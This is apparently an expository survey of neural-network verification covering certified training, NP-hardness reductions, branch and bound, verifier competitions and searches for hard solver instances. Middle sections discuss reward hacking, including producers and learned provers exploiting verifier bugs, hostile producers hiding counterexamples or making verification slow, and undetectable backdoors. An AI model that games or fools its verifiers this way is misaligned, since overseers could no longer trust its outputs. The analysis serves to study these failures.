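The verifier could not prove the teachers robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, but it proved the students robust on nearly every image where the attacks had failed. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller perturbation limit, the share of images proved robust was only 3.3 percentage points below the share that survived the attacks, so the student's true robustness is known to within that margin.

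The opposite of the third premise holds for this producer. Its search benefits from something that makes verification easier, and its instances are far easier to verify than those from a network of the same design trained without regard to the verifier. This is enough to refute the claim that optimized search always leads to hard instances.

But there is still a tradeoff between verifiability and accuracy. When Melis and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. The share of images proved robust also rose at first, then dropped sharply. The tradeoff is greatest for larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 steps, the best leaderboard model keeps 75.28% accuracy under attack, whereas the best proved figure in the comparison by Melis and colleagues is 40.4%, from a specialised architecture without ReLUs.

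Progress has also been slow. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the students improved on the best earlier ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 percentage points. One of Kaulen's networks reached 66.0% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller limit, about a point more than the student in the table.

This kind of training also doesn't eliminate slow instances. Kaulen trained a narrower and a wider network for that CIFAR-10 task. The wider one was more accurate, at 85.4% against 83.5%, but α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one, so its proved share was lower, at 60.3% against 66.0%. If the property held for every image that timed out, the wider network would be slightly more robust than the narrower one.

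A network may also be easy to verify only with the verifier it was trained for. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment by Raghunathan and colleagues with two methods, each of which trains networks to suit its own check. Each check was much less effective on networks trained for the other. One verifier's high success rate on networks trained for it may therefore be a poor guide to how well another verifier would do.

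### Rewards for passing the verifier

Some producers receive a reward whenever the verifier accepts an artifact. They get no reward for a timeout, so their search tends to move away from slow instances. But they get the same reward when the verifier wrongly accepts an artifact, or when it correctly verifies a property that doesn't capture what the user intended.

Wrong verdicts can dominate even if the producer simply keeps trying. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate has the property and passes, and $q$ the chance that it lacks the property and passes anyway. If the producer draws independent candidates until one passes, the chance that the accepted one is wrong is

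$$\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

Suppose $q$ is one in a million. On an easy task with $p = 0.1$, about one acceptance in 100,000 is wrong, so a benchmark of easy tasks would make the verifier look almost perfect. On a task so hard that $p$ is also one in a million, half of acceptances are wrong. If the producer is trying to prove a false statement, $p$ is zero and every acceptance is wrong.

This effect can occur without a signal, but a signal can make it worse. The signal usually doesn't get stronger as a search nears a bug, so the search must first find the bug by chance. After that, the reward reinforces whatever produced the acceptance. Learned provers have exploited bugs in proof checkers this way.

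Many AI alignment researchers expect this to happen generally, and argue that a strong optimizer will exploit errors in whatever grades it. Choosing the best-graded of many options favours those whose grades are too high, even if nobody intends it, and the effect grows with the number of options. For example, design rules for bridges work when the engineers following them want a safe bridge, but a search for the cheapest structure that satisfies the same rules might find one that falls down.

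Others reply that this results from a particular design, which developers can avoid. An agent has a reason to look for errors in the grader if it aims for a high grade, but not if it aims for the thing being graded. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true has no use for a bug in the proof checker. On this view, it is a mistake to build an agent that maximizes a grader's output and then try to make the grader impossible to fool, because the agent and the grader work against each other.

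Researchers also disagree about whether the safety properties of an AI system must withstand adversarial search even when no outsider is attacking it. Those who think they must argue that an agent that compares many plans by their predicted value is likely to choose one whose value it overestimates. Their opponents answer that a planner is the agent's tool, not an independent adversary, so an agent that knows its judgement is fallible can avoid searching for plans that exploit it. They add that people manage without flawless values, and that if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a more basic mistake.

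Part of the disagreement is about how much robustness the word "adversarial" implies. A modest requirement is that strong selection for a high grade should still produce more of what the grade is meant to measure. A stricter requirement, robustness against someone who wants a high grade and a bad result, is harder to meet. But if the grade and the real goal compete for the same limited resource, raising one lowers the other, and the modest requirement may become just as hard to meet.

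The reply about the agent's aims helps only partly with verification, because it concerns how a trained agent makes decisions. If training rewards the verifier's acceptance, it also reinforces outputs the verifier wrongly accepts, whatever the agent was aiming for. A developer could avoid this by training on something else and using the verifier only as a final check.

The pessimistic view applies to graders that estimate quality, since any estimate can be too high, but not to sound verifiers, whose guarantees hold however hard the producer searches. Certified training optimizes networks directly against a verifier's bounds, and a separate verifier can prove the finished networks' robustness. Against a sound verifier, the search can exploit only what the soundness proof leaves out, such as bugs in the code or a badly chosen property.

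### A hostile producer who knows the verifier

A hostile producer can aim at the failure directly instead of depending on a lucky correlation. If it wants an instance that is slow to verify, it can reverse the approach of Xiao and colleagues. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, turns a network's stable units into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. The tool supplied one of the benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues. Every property that was true of the original network is true of the new one but is harder to verify, so the way a producer writes a function down can be enough to make verification slow.

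Such a network does little harm if the user rejects any artifact whose verification times out. The user can ask for a version that is easier to check, and an honest producer has a reason to supply one. The tactic mainly helps producers whose users accept artifacts after a timeout, or producers who profit from delay.

A wrong verdict helps a hostile producer more, but it requires an error in the verifier. The producer can make such an error harder to notice. The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench, another of the competition's benchmarks, to expose unsound verifiers. It includes false properties whose counterexamples are deliberately hard for gradient attacks to find. A hostile trainer could hide counterexamples in the same way. An attack would then find nothing, and the user would have no evidence against a mistaken proof.

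*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a hidden failure that no efficient test will detect. A sound verifier would still never certify a property that the failure violates. It would most likely time out, and the user could not tell that timeout from one on a harmless network that is slow to verify.

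## Why checking a network exactly is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, in the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early exact verifier. Unless P equals NP, the worst-case running time of every exact verifier therefore grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. The proof translates Boolean satisfiability problems into networks, so a fast exact verifier could also solve those problems quickly.

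### What NP-hard means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check.

The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. For example, $(x_1 \vee \neg x_2 \vee x_3)$ is true if $x_1$ is true, $x_2$ is false or $x_3$ is true. Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the clauses, but $n$ variables have $2^n$ assignments, and nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find one that makes every clause true.

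A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT is enough to show that another problem is too. Such a reduction translates every 3-SAT formula into an instance of the other problem with the corresponding answer.

A counterexample is a short proof that a network is unsafe, but no equally short proof is known for safe networks in general. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists verification as co-NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

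### From a formula to a network

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a compact reduction with four ReLUs per clause. The network has one input $x_i$ per variable, which can take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A literal has the value $x_i$ if it is the variable itself and $1-x_i$ if it is the negation. For a clause whose literals have values $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$, the network computes

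$$\frac{2}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\ell_j-\frac12\Big)\;-\;\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3}{3}-\frac13\Big),$$

and its output is the sum of these terms over all clauses. When every input is 0 or 1, the first three ReLUs add 1/3 for each true literal, and the fourth subtracts 1/3 for each true literal after the first.

| True literals in the clause | First three ReLUs | Fourth ReLU | Total |
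|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

Each true clause thus contributes 1/3 and each false clause nothing.

A verifier must also consider inputs such as 0.4, which do not correspond to any assignment. The reduction would fail if one of them gave a higher output than every assignment does. To rule this out, let $L$ be the average of the clause's three literal values and $D$ the sum of their distances from the nearest whole number. The clause's term then simplifies to

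$$\min\Big(L,\frac13\Big)-\frac{D}{3},$$

which is never more than 1/3. Now round every input to 0 or 1. If the clause is true after rounding, its term becomes exactly 1/3, so it has not dropped. If the clause is false after rounding, each literal had a value of at most 1/2 before. Each value was then its own distance from the nearest whole number, so $D = 3L$ and the term was at most zero. Rounding makes it exactly zero. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and for a formula with $m$ clauses

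$$\max_{x\in[0,1]^n} g(x)=\frac{m-u}{3},$$

where $g$ is the network's output and $u$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

A verifier can determine whether the formula is satisfiable by checking whether the network's output always stays below a threshold between $(m-1)/3$ and $m/3$. The network is unsafe exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A polynomial-time exact verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, even if it worked only for networks with a single hidden layer.

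ReLUs make exact verification hard. Wurm notes that the usual verification problems are in P for networks whose units all output their input unchanged. For ReLU networks, some other security questions, such as whether a private part of the input can affect the output, are as hard as ordinary verification. Others, such as whether a network has a backdoor, are probably harder. A network has a backdoor if some trigger works on every input, and Wurm proves that a version of this problem with a finite set of trigger values lies one level higher in the hierarchy of complexity classes. Unless that hierarchy collapses, a polynomial number of robustness checks cannot replace the search for a trigger.

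### An example with eight clauses

Soltanalian also gives a pair of small networks whose formulas use three variables and differ in one clause. The first formula contains all eight clauses that can be made by negating some, all or none of the variables. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so $u=1$ and the maximum output is 7/3.

The second formula replaces $(x_1\vee x_2\vee x_3)$, the only clause that is false when all three variables are false, with a copy of another clause, which in the table is $(\neg x_1\vee\neg x_2\vee\neg x_3)$.

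| $x_1x_2x_3$ | False clause in the first formula | Output of the first network | Output of the second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | $x_1\vee x_2\vee x_3$ | 7/3 | **8/3** |
| 001 | $x_1\vee x_2\vee\neg x_3$ | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| 010 | $x_1\vee\neg x_2\vee x_3$ | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| 011 | $x_1\vee\neg x_2\vee\neg x_3$ | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| 100 | $\neg x_1\vee x_2\vee x_3$ | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| 101 | $\neg x_1\vee x_2\vee\neg x_3$ | 7/3 | 7/3 |
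| 110 | $\neg x_1\vee\neg x_2\vee x_3$ | 7/3 | 7/3 |
| 111 | $\neg x_1\vee\neg x_2\vee\neg x_3$ | 7/3 | 2 |

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 2.5. The first network is safe, because its maximum is about 2.33. The second is unsafe, because the input 000 gives about 2.67.

Random tests can easily miss this small failure region. By the simplified formula, the second network's output exceeds 2.5 only if the three inputs add up to less than 1/16, which happens in at most 1/24,576 of the cube's volume. A thousand uniformly random inputs would very probably all pass.

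### Branch and bound

Most leading exact verifiers use branch and bound, a method that splits a problem into cases whenever a quick bound on the output is too loose to settle it. A common split is on the sign of an unstable ReLU's input.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method on a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The property to prove is that the output plus 2.5 is never negative. Each bound yields a score, and a positive score proves the property for that case.

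1. The verifier bounds the whole problem and gets −2.1. It runs the network on the suspected counterexample, which turns out not to violate the property, so the result is a false alarm.
2. It splits on one ReLU. The two cases score −1.8 and −2, and both are false alarms.
3. It splits both cases again. Two of the four new cases score 0.4, which proves the property for them. A third scores −0.3 and is another false alarm. The fourth scores −1.4, and its suspected counterexample is real, so the verifier stops and reports that the property is false.

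This took seven bounds. Zhang and colleagues' own method splits the case with the lowest score first and needs five. On 690 problems, it was up to 25 times faster than existing methods for MNIST and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10. The gains were largest where the property was false. A good order helps less when the property is true, because the verifier must then prove every case.

The safe network from the eight-clause example shows why the number of cases can grow exponentially. Interval bounds put its maximum at 8, far above the true maximum of 7/3, because they allow $x_1$ and $\neg x_1$ to be true at the same time. Splitting on whether $x_1$ is above or below 1/2 removes this contradiction for one variable. After splits on all three variables, a linear program can compute the exact maximum in each of the eight cases. But a formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ such cases, about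 $10^{30}$. Better bounds and clever splitting avoid most of them on many formulas, but the hardness result implies that no such improvement gives polynomial running time on all formulas unless P equals NP.

### Does random noise make verification easy?

Perhaps the hard networks depend on precisely chosen weights, and a tiny random change to those weights would make them easy to check. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice but takes exponential time on some carefully constructed problems. Spielman and Teng explained this in 2004 with smoothed analysis, which adds slight random noise to every number in a problem and measures the average running time over that noise. For the simplex method, this average is polynomial even for the worst starting problem.

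Soltanalian asks whether the same holds for exact verification. The adversary chooses a base network with weights between −1 and 1. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ (about 0.0005), and the results are rounded to a fine grid and clipped. The input range and the threshold do not change.

The theorem assumes, as most complexity theorists believe, that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most one third. Under that assumption, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of every base network.

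The proof needs a gap that the noise cannot close. In the basic reduction, a formula with one unavoidable false clause gives a maximum only 1/3 below that of a satisfiable formula. This difference stays the same as the formula grows, while the number of noisy parameters grows with $m$, so in a large network the noise could change the answer. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Håstad from 2001, which implies that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The maximum output is then either $m/3$ or at most $0.3m$. With the threshold halfway between, the margin on each side is

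$$\frac12\Big(\frac{m}{3}-\frac{3m}{10}\Big)=\frac{m}{60}\approx 0.0167\,m.$$

The effect of the noise also grows in proportion to $m$, but more slowly. Soltanalian bounds how far a change in each parameter can move the output, and these bounds add up to at most $23m$. The average size of the noise in one parameter is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected bound on the total shift is

$$23m\times 0.8\times 2^{-11}\approx 0.009\,m,$$

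or little more than half the margin. Independent noise in many parameters rarely strays far from its average, so the probability that the answer changes is at most $e^{-m/8}$. A fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore solve 3-SAT. One would build the network, add the noise oneself, run the verifier and almost always get the right answer for the original formula.

Soltanalian checked this scaling with copies of the eight-clause networks. At a noise level of 0.042, far above the theorem's, a single copy kept its correct answer 69.5% of the time and a sum of 128 copies did so 99.1% of the time. In another test, only one copy had an unavoidable false clause, so the margin stayed constant. The noise level at which the proof's bound still guaranteed the answer half the time fell from about 0.00115 for one copy to 0.0000085 for 128.

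The proof implies slightly more than the theorem states, because it still works if the verifier exceeds its time limit on up to 30% of the noisy copies. So for any polynomial time limit, there are base networks whose noisy copies are often slow to verify, and randomly changing the weights is not a reliable way to avoid this.

But these base networks are translations of logic formulas that an adversary chose. The theorem does not predict how long verification takes for networks trained on photographs, and Soltanalian stresses that training may produce structure that makes verification easy. The theorem also does not rule out fast methods for networks with few inputs or few unstable ReLUs. Wurm examines a related, harder problem in which the verifier must consider every combination of weights within given ranges. This problem remains hard even for networks without nonlinear units.

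### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-hardness does not distinguish a running time of $2^n$ from one of $2^{\sqrt n}$, since neither is polynomial. To get sharper lower bounds, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as stated in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), there is a constant $c>0$ such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{cn}$, ignoring factors polynomial in the formula's length.

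In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, so for large enough $n$ it falls below $cn$ for every positive $c$.

Every exponential lower bound that relied on the hypothesis has lost its support, including the one for verification. The reduction uses only four ReLUs per clause, so the hypothesis would have implied that exactly verifying a network with $N$ ReLUs takes time $2^{cN}$ for some positive $c$. That may still be true, but showing it would require a different argument.

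Brunner and colleagues propose a replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt introduced in 1990. It rules out running times of $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for formulas of length $L$ and any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. Many of the old lower bounds still hold under this hypothesis with a slightly smaller exponent. The general theorem of Brunner and colleagues also applies to Soltanalian's reduction, so if the hypothesis holds, no exact verifier runs in time $2^{N^{0.99}}$ on all networks with $N$ ReLUs. For practical purposes, this is almost as restrictive as the old bound.

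The refutation doesn't affect NP-hardness, because the reduction from 3-SAT doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Whether P equals NP is still open. Soltanalian's theorem about noise also still holds, since it assumes only that NP is not contained in BPP.

Some other problems do get faster algorithms, including Cluster Editing, which asks whether $k$ edge changes can turn a graph into separate, fully connected groups. The old hypothesis implied that no algorithm for it has a running time whose exponential part grows more slowly than $c^k$ for every $c>1$. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) uses the new 3-SAT algorithms to construct such an algorithm.

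Such transfers require a compact translation into 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes graph problems for which the natural translation needs about $n\log n$ variables, which is too many for the new algorithms to run in subexponential time. Exact verification probably has a similar problem, because a translation would have to represent the network's arithmetic bit by bit.

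The new algorithms are also no faster than older ones at any practical size. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's method would overtake the best older algorithms for general 3-SAT only at about $2^{8.6\times10^{9}}$ variables. Writing that number in binary would take about 8.6 billion digits.

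### What verifiers manage in practice

Verifiers can do much better in practice than the worst case suggests, as the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues shows. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It gave one incorrect result and no answer for the other 208 instances, about 6% of the track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came second with 3,108 correct answers.

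The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Random 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, mostly binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
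| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier settled every instance for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but failed on more than a third of the instances for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 instances allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs stable. Attention in transformers uses nonlinear operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

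Like the hardness proof, the 3-SAT benchmark encodes formulas as networks. Edoardo Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas with up to 100 variables and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer. Four verifiers solved all 100, so instances of this size are not necessarily slow to solve just because the general problem is NP-hard. Two weaker tools, NNV and n2v, found a counterexample for every satisfiable formula but could not prove safety for any of the unsatisfiable ones.

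The same imbalance appears across the whole track. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple runs a gradient attack and then computes bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but completed only 544 proofs, 27% as many. A quick search is often enough to find a failure, but proving that none exists usually takes branch and bound or something equally thorough.

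Verifiers have improved greatly on individual benchmarks. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, the instances took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

The overall success rate depends strongly on how the proposers chose the instances. Almost a third of the main track comes from one benchmark of 1,080 randomly selected sentence-classification instances. Its networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled every instance. Without this benchmark, α,β-CROWN's success rate drops from 94% to 91%. By contrast, the CIFAR-100 benchmark, like some other image benchmarks, leaves out the easily verified images, and only a small proportion of its images have known adversarial examples. The 20% of instances left without an answer therefore overstates how often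 the verifier would fail on ordinary test images.

The rules generally limit the total time for a benchmark to six hours, so a benchmark with 200 instances can allow less than two minutes for each. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks both set the limit at 100 seconds. A timeout doesn't show how much longer the instance would have taken, which could be minutes or years.

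## Searching for instances that make a solver slow

A proof that some instances make a solver slow does not show that a search could find them. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) tested whether a search could do so for exact solvers of four NP-hard problems: 3-SAT, the travelling salesman problem (find the shortest round trip through a set of cities), the Hamiltonian cycle problem (decide whether a graph has a round trip that visits every vertex once) and flow-shop scheduling (pass a set of jobs through a row of machines and finish as early as possible).

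### Running time as the objective

Fravel and colleagues define an instance's hardness as the processor time a named solver needs to solve it on a fixed machine. They define it relative to a solver because, for any single instance, a program could store the answer and return it immediately. When they search for instances that slow several solvers at once, they count only the fastest solver's time, so an instance is hard only if every solver is slow on it.

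The search works as follows.

1. The researchers fix the size of the instance and write every instance of that size as a list of numbers. A 3-SAT formula with 200 variables and 1,000 clauses becomes 3,000 integers, each of which picks one of the 400 possible literals.
2. An optimizer proposes a list, and a decoder turns it into an instance.
3. The solver solves the instance, usually several times, and the program combines the running times into one number.
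4. The optimizer receives this number and uses it to choose its next proposal.
5. After up to 100,000 proposals, the researchers take the slowest instances and time them again on a separate, quiet machine.

The search uses no gradient. An attack on a classifier gets a slope for every pixel from one backward pass, whereas an optimizer here gets a single number from measuring each candidate. For the SAT formulas, it gets about 33 measurements per integer it has to set. The optimizers come from Nevergrad, a library of several hundred general-purpose methods, many of which keep a population of good candidates and vary them.

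### How far the search got beyond random draws

The table gives running times in seconds. A champion is the slowest instance from a guided search, and a typical draw is the median of 1,000 random instances.

| Problem | Typical draw | Hardest random draw | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, 200 variables | 0.01 | 0.47 | 12.0 |
| Travelling salesman, 20 cities | – | 0.85 | 13.5 |
| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 vertices | – | 0.35 | 1.12 |
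| Flow shop, 8 jobs and 4 machines | 0.027 | 0.67 | 7.24 |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs and 5 machines | 0.13 | 4.50 | 238.6 |

In the larger flow-shop problem, the solver took less than 5 seconds on each of 100,000 randomly drawn instances. By the rule of three, at most about 3 in 100,000 instances from that distribution take 5 seconds or longer. The search found an instance that takes almost four minutes, using half as many evaluations per run.

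A successful search uses more computing than random sampling with the same number of evaluations, because the instances it tests become slower to solve. Fravel and colleagues partly compensated for this by giving several random controls more draws, in one case over six times as many.

For Hamiltonian cycles, the gain was only about threefold on the solver's original random seeds and less than twofold on new ones. The slowest graphs found have few edges and are two or three edges short of having a Hamiltonian cycle. Random graphs of similar density were already fairly slow to solve. Fravel and colleagues cannot tell whether the small graphs, the encoding or the search budget limited the gain.

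In SAT, a second version of the search could also vary the number of clauses. The slowest formula it found had 889 clauses for 200 variables. This ratio of 4.4 is close to the ratio of about 4.27 at which random formulas are known to be hardest, although the search had no information about that threshold. The ratio explains only part of the slowness, because this formula took 11.1 seconds and a random formula at the threshold took 0.94.

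### Overfitting to the solver's random choices

Concorde, the travelling salesman solver, makes random choices that depend on a starting number called a seed. The search timed each instance on seeds 1 to 7, and the final test used seeds 8 to 30. One champion fell from 9.97 seconds in the search to 1.31 in the final test, so most of its apparent difficulty came from bad luck with the first seven seeds. The champion in the table fell less, from 13.5 seconds to 7.99, and the large flow-shop champion barely changed, from 238.6 seconds to 235.3.

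Selecting for slowness also favoured instances with timing errors. Some instances looked slow only because other jobs were competing for the processor on the shared computers that ran the searches, so the final timings come from a separate machine.

### Does hardness carry over to other solvers?

The SAT search targeted three solvers at once, and the champion's 12.0 seconds is the fastest solver's time. The table shows how champions performed on solvers that the search had not targeted.

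| Champion | Solver attacked | Seconds | Other solver | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Fastest of three | 12.0 | kissat | 9.2 |
| SAT | Fastest of three | 12.0 | march | 0.63 |
| Flow shop, 6 × 4 | CP-SAT | 18.2 | CP Optimizer | 0.33 |
| Flow shop, 6 × 4 | CP Optimizer | 0.54 | CP-SAT | 0.78 |
| Flow shop, 8 × 4 | CP Optimizer | 7.24 | CP-SAT | over 60 |
| Flow shop, 10 × 5 | CP Optimizer | 238.6 | CP-SAT | over 600 |

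Kissat takes nearly as long on the SAT champion as the solvers under attack, which work in much the same way. But march, a solver that tests the consequences of both values of a variable before it branches, finishes in 0.63 seconds. The champion is still harder for march than the hardest random draw, which takes 0.08 seconds, and the random formula at the threshold, which takes 0.12. Similarly, the solving time for the small flow-shop champion drops from 18.2 seconds to 0.33 on CP Optimizer, which is still longer than the 0.18 seconds that solver needs for its hardest of 100,000 random draws.

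The two larger flow-shop champions are the clearest cases of transfer. The search targeted only CP Optimizer, yet CP-SAT could not prove a schedule optimal for either champion within its time limit. CP-SAT may simply be slower on problems this large. There are no CP-SAT times for random instances of the same sizes, so it is uncertain how much of the difficulty is due to the search.

A search can also look for instances that are hard for several solvers at once. Fravel and colleagues searched against four different kinds of SAT solver together, including march, and the hardest instance they found took each solver at least 1.36 seconds. That is far below 12 seconds but more than 130 times as long as a typical random instance takes.

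### Expert designs are still harder

Fravel and colleagues also compared their two SAT champions with 498 formulas from past SAT competitions that were no larger. The weaker champion, which took 11.1 seconds, was harder than 78% of them. Every formula at least as hard as it came from one of seven families that people had designed to be difficult, typically by hiding a contradiction about counting or parity. All five solvers took more than 60 seconds on a formula based on van der Waerden numbers, which concern evenly spaced patterns in coloured sequences.

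Other expert designs are hard for only some solvers. One classic formula encodes the claim that 12 pigeons fit into 11 holes with no two sharing a hole. The solver MiniSat fails to refute it within a minute, but a solver that detects symmetry does so in 0.009 seconds. None of the three targeted solvers has such a shortcut for the evolved formula.

For the travelling salesman problem, the hardest 20-city instance the search found took several times longer to solve than the hardest of 58 classical benchmark instances with up to 300 cities. But it was easier than most of the 40 instances in a collection designed to be hard for the solver Concorde, 23 of which took more than a minute.

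The searches therefore found rare slow instances without getting close to the worst case. Fravel and colleagues claim only a lower bound on how slow a named solver can be, for a given encoding and search budget. They make no claim about worst-case complexity or about why the slowest instances they found are slow. Their optimizer was rewarded directly for slowness, so the experiments do not test the premise that an ordinary producer gains from something correlated with slowness.

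### Learned search against verification tools

An earlier tool, *BanditFuzz* (Scott, Mora and Ganesh, 2020), used learning to slow down SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas about numbers, text strings and other data. Many program verifiers rely on these solvers. BanditFuzz repeatedly inserts a construct, such as a floating-point addition, into a formula. If the change makes the target solver slower relative to a reference solver, the tool becomes more likely to choose that construct again. Scott and colleagues measured an improvement of up to 31% over random, mutation-based and evolutionary methods given the same amount of time.

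Scott (2024), in *Meta-Solving via Machine Learning for Automated Reasoning*, tested a later version of BanditFuzz on 52 kinds of formula. In all 52, it produced a larger gap between target and reference solvers than random generation did, by between 12% and 399%. In 20 of them it reached the largest gap that the scoring allowed, so its true advantage there may be greater. But random generation alone reached more than half the maximum gap in 14 of the 52. Slow formulas are therefore not rare for every solver, and where they are common, random testing works reasonably well.

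Many of these formulas are slow because of mistakes in the solver rather than because the problems are difficult. According to an abstract for a University of Waterloo seminar, the solver cvc5 can handle some problems of over a gigabyte yet fails on others that fit on one screen. If another solver handles such a small problem quickly, a programming error probably caused the failure. In one of Scott's experiments, the target solvers CVC4 and Bitwuzla shared a component for floating-point arithmetic. Over 25 formulas, the reference solver Z3 scored 3,018 seconds in total, while Bitwuzla timed out on every one. Scott warns that such formulas may stop being slow once developers fix the errors.

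*EvolveGen* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to hardware model checkers, which prove that a circuit can never reach a forbidden state. It builds a small program from arithmetic operations, loops and branches. A compiler then turns the program into two circuits, one of them heavily optimized. If the program multiplies and adds in a loop, for example, one circuit might reuse a single multiplier at every step while the other lays out all the steps side by side. The model checker must prove that the two circuits always give the same result.

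One learning agent chooses whether to modify an earlier program or start a new one, and another chooses the modification. Solving every problem would take too long, so the reward is a predicted solving time based on the circuit's structure and a brief run of a model checker. The prediction is rough, explaining between 46% and 60% of the variation in solving time for the three model checkers with reported accuracy.

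The table shows the average solving time of the ten hardest problems that each tool generated in 24 hours. The limit was 3,600 seconds.

| Model checker | AIGen | AIGFuzz | FuzzBtor | EvolveGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-PDR | 17 s | 243 s | 3,600 s | 3,600 s |
| IC3Ref | 18 s | 295 s | 4 s | 3,600 s |
| rIC3 | 70 s | 59 s | 6 s | 3,600 s |
| Pono | – | – | 64 s | 3,466 s |

EvolveGen's circuits were also smaller. FuzzBtor matched EvolveGen on ABC-PDR, but with circuits more than ten times as large. However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of learning, because the other three tools generate random circuits or formulas instead of pairs of equivalent designs. Proving two very different designs equivalent may be hard even when nobody has searched for a difficult pair. A fairer control would pass random programs through EvolveGen's compiler.

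The results also reversed the ranking of two model checkers. rIC3 beat Pono in one track of a 2024 competition, but it was slower than Pono on the problems that EvolveGen generated to slow Pono down.

### A generator that learns to write hard problems

These searches return individual instances, so finding a new one requires more searching. In *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to write hard instances directly. The instances are mixed-integer linear programs, optimization problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. During training, the solver SCIP attempted each problem, and the model's reward rose with the number of cases SCIP had to examine. After training, the model writes new problems without running a solver.

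On two families of problems, training raised the median number of cases to between 1.7 and 5 times its previous level. This gain is modest compared with the best flow-shop champion, but it applies to the model's typical output rather than to one exceptional instance. The trained model's problems were also harder for HiGHS and Gurobi, two solvers not used in training.

The reward needed careful design because a model can increase a solver's work without making the underlying problem harder, for example by writing a larger problem or using badly scaled numbers. Singla and colleagues gave no reward for several such tricks and measured difficulty only after the solver had simplified the problem. They also rewarded the model for keeping to the requested size.

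### From one bad instance to a theorem

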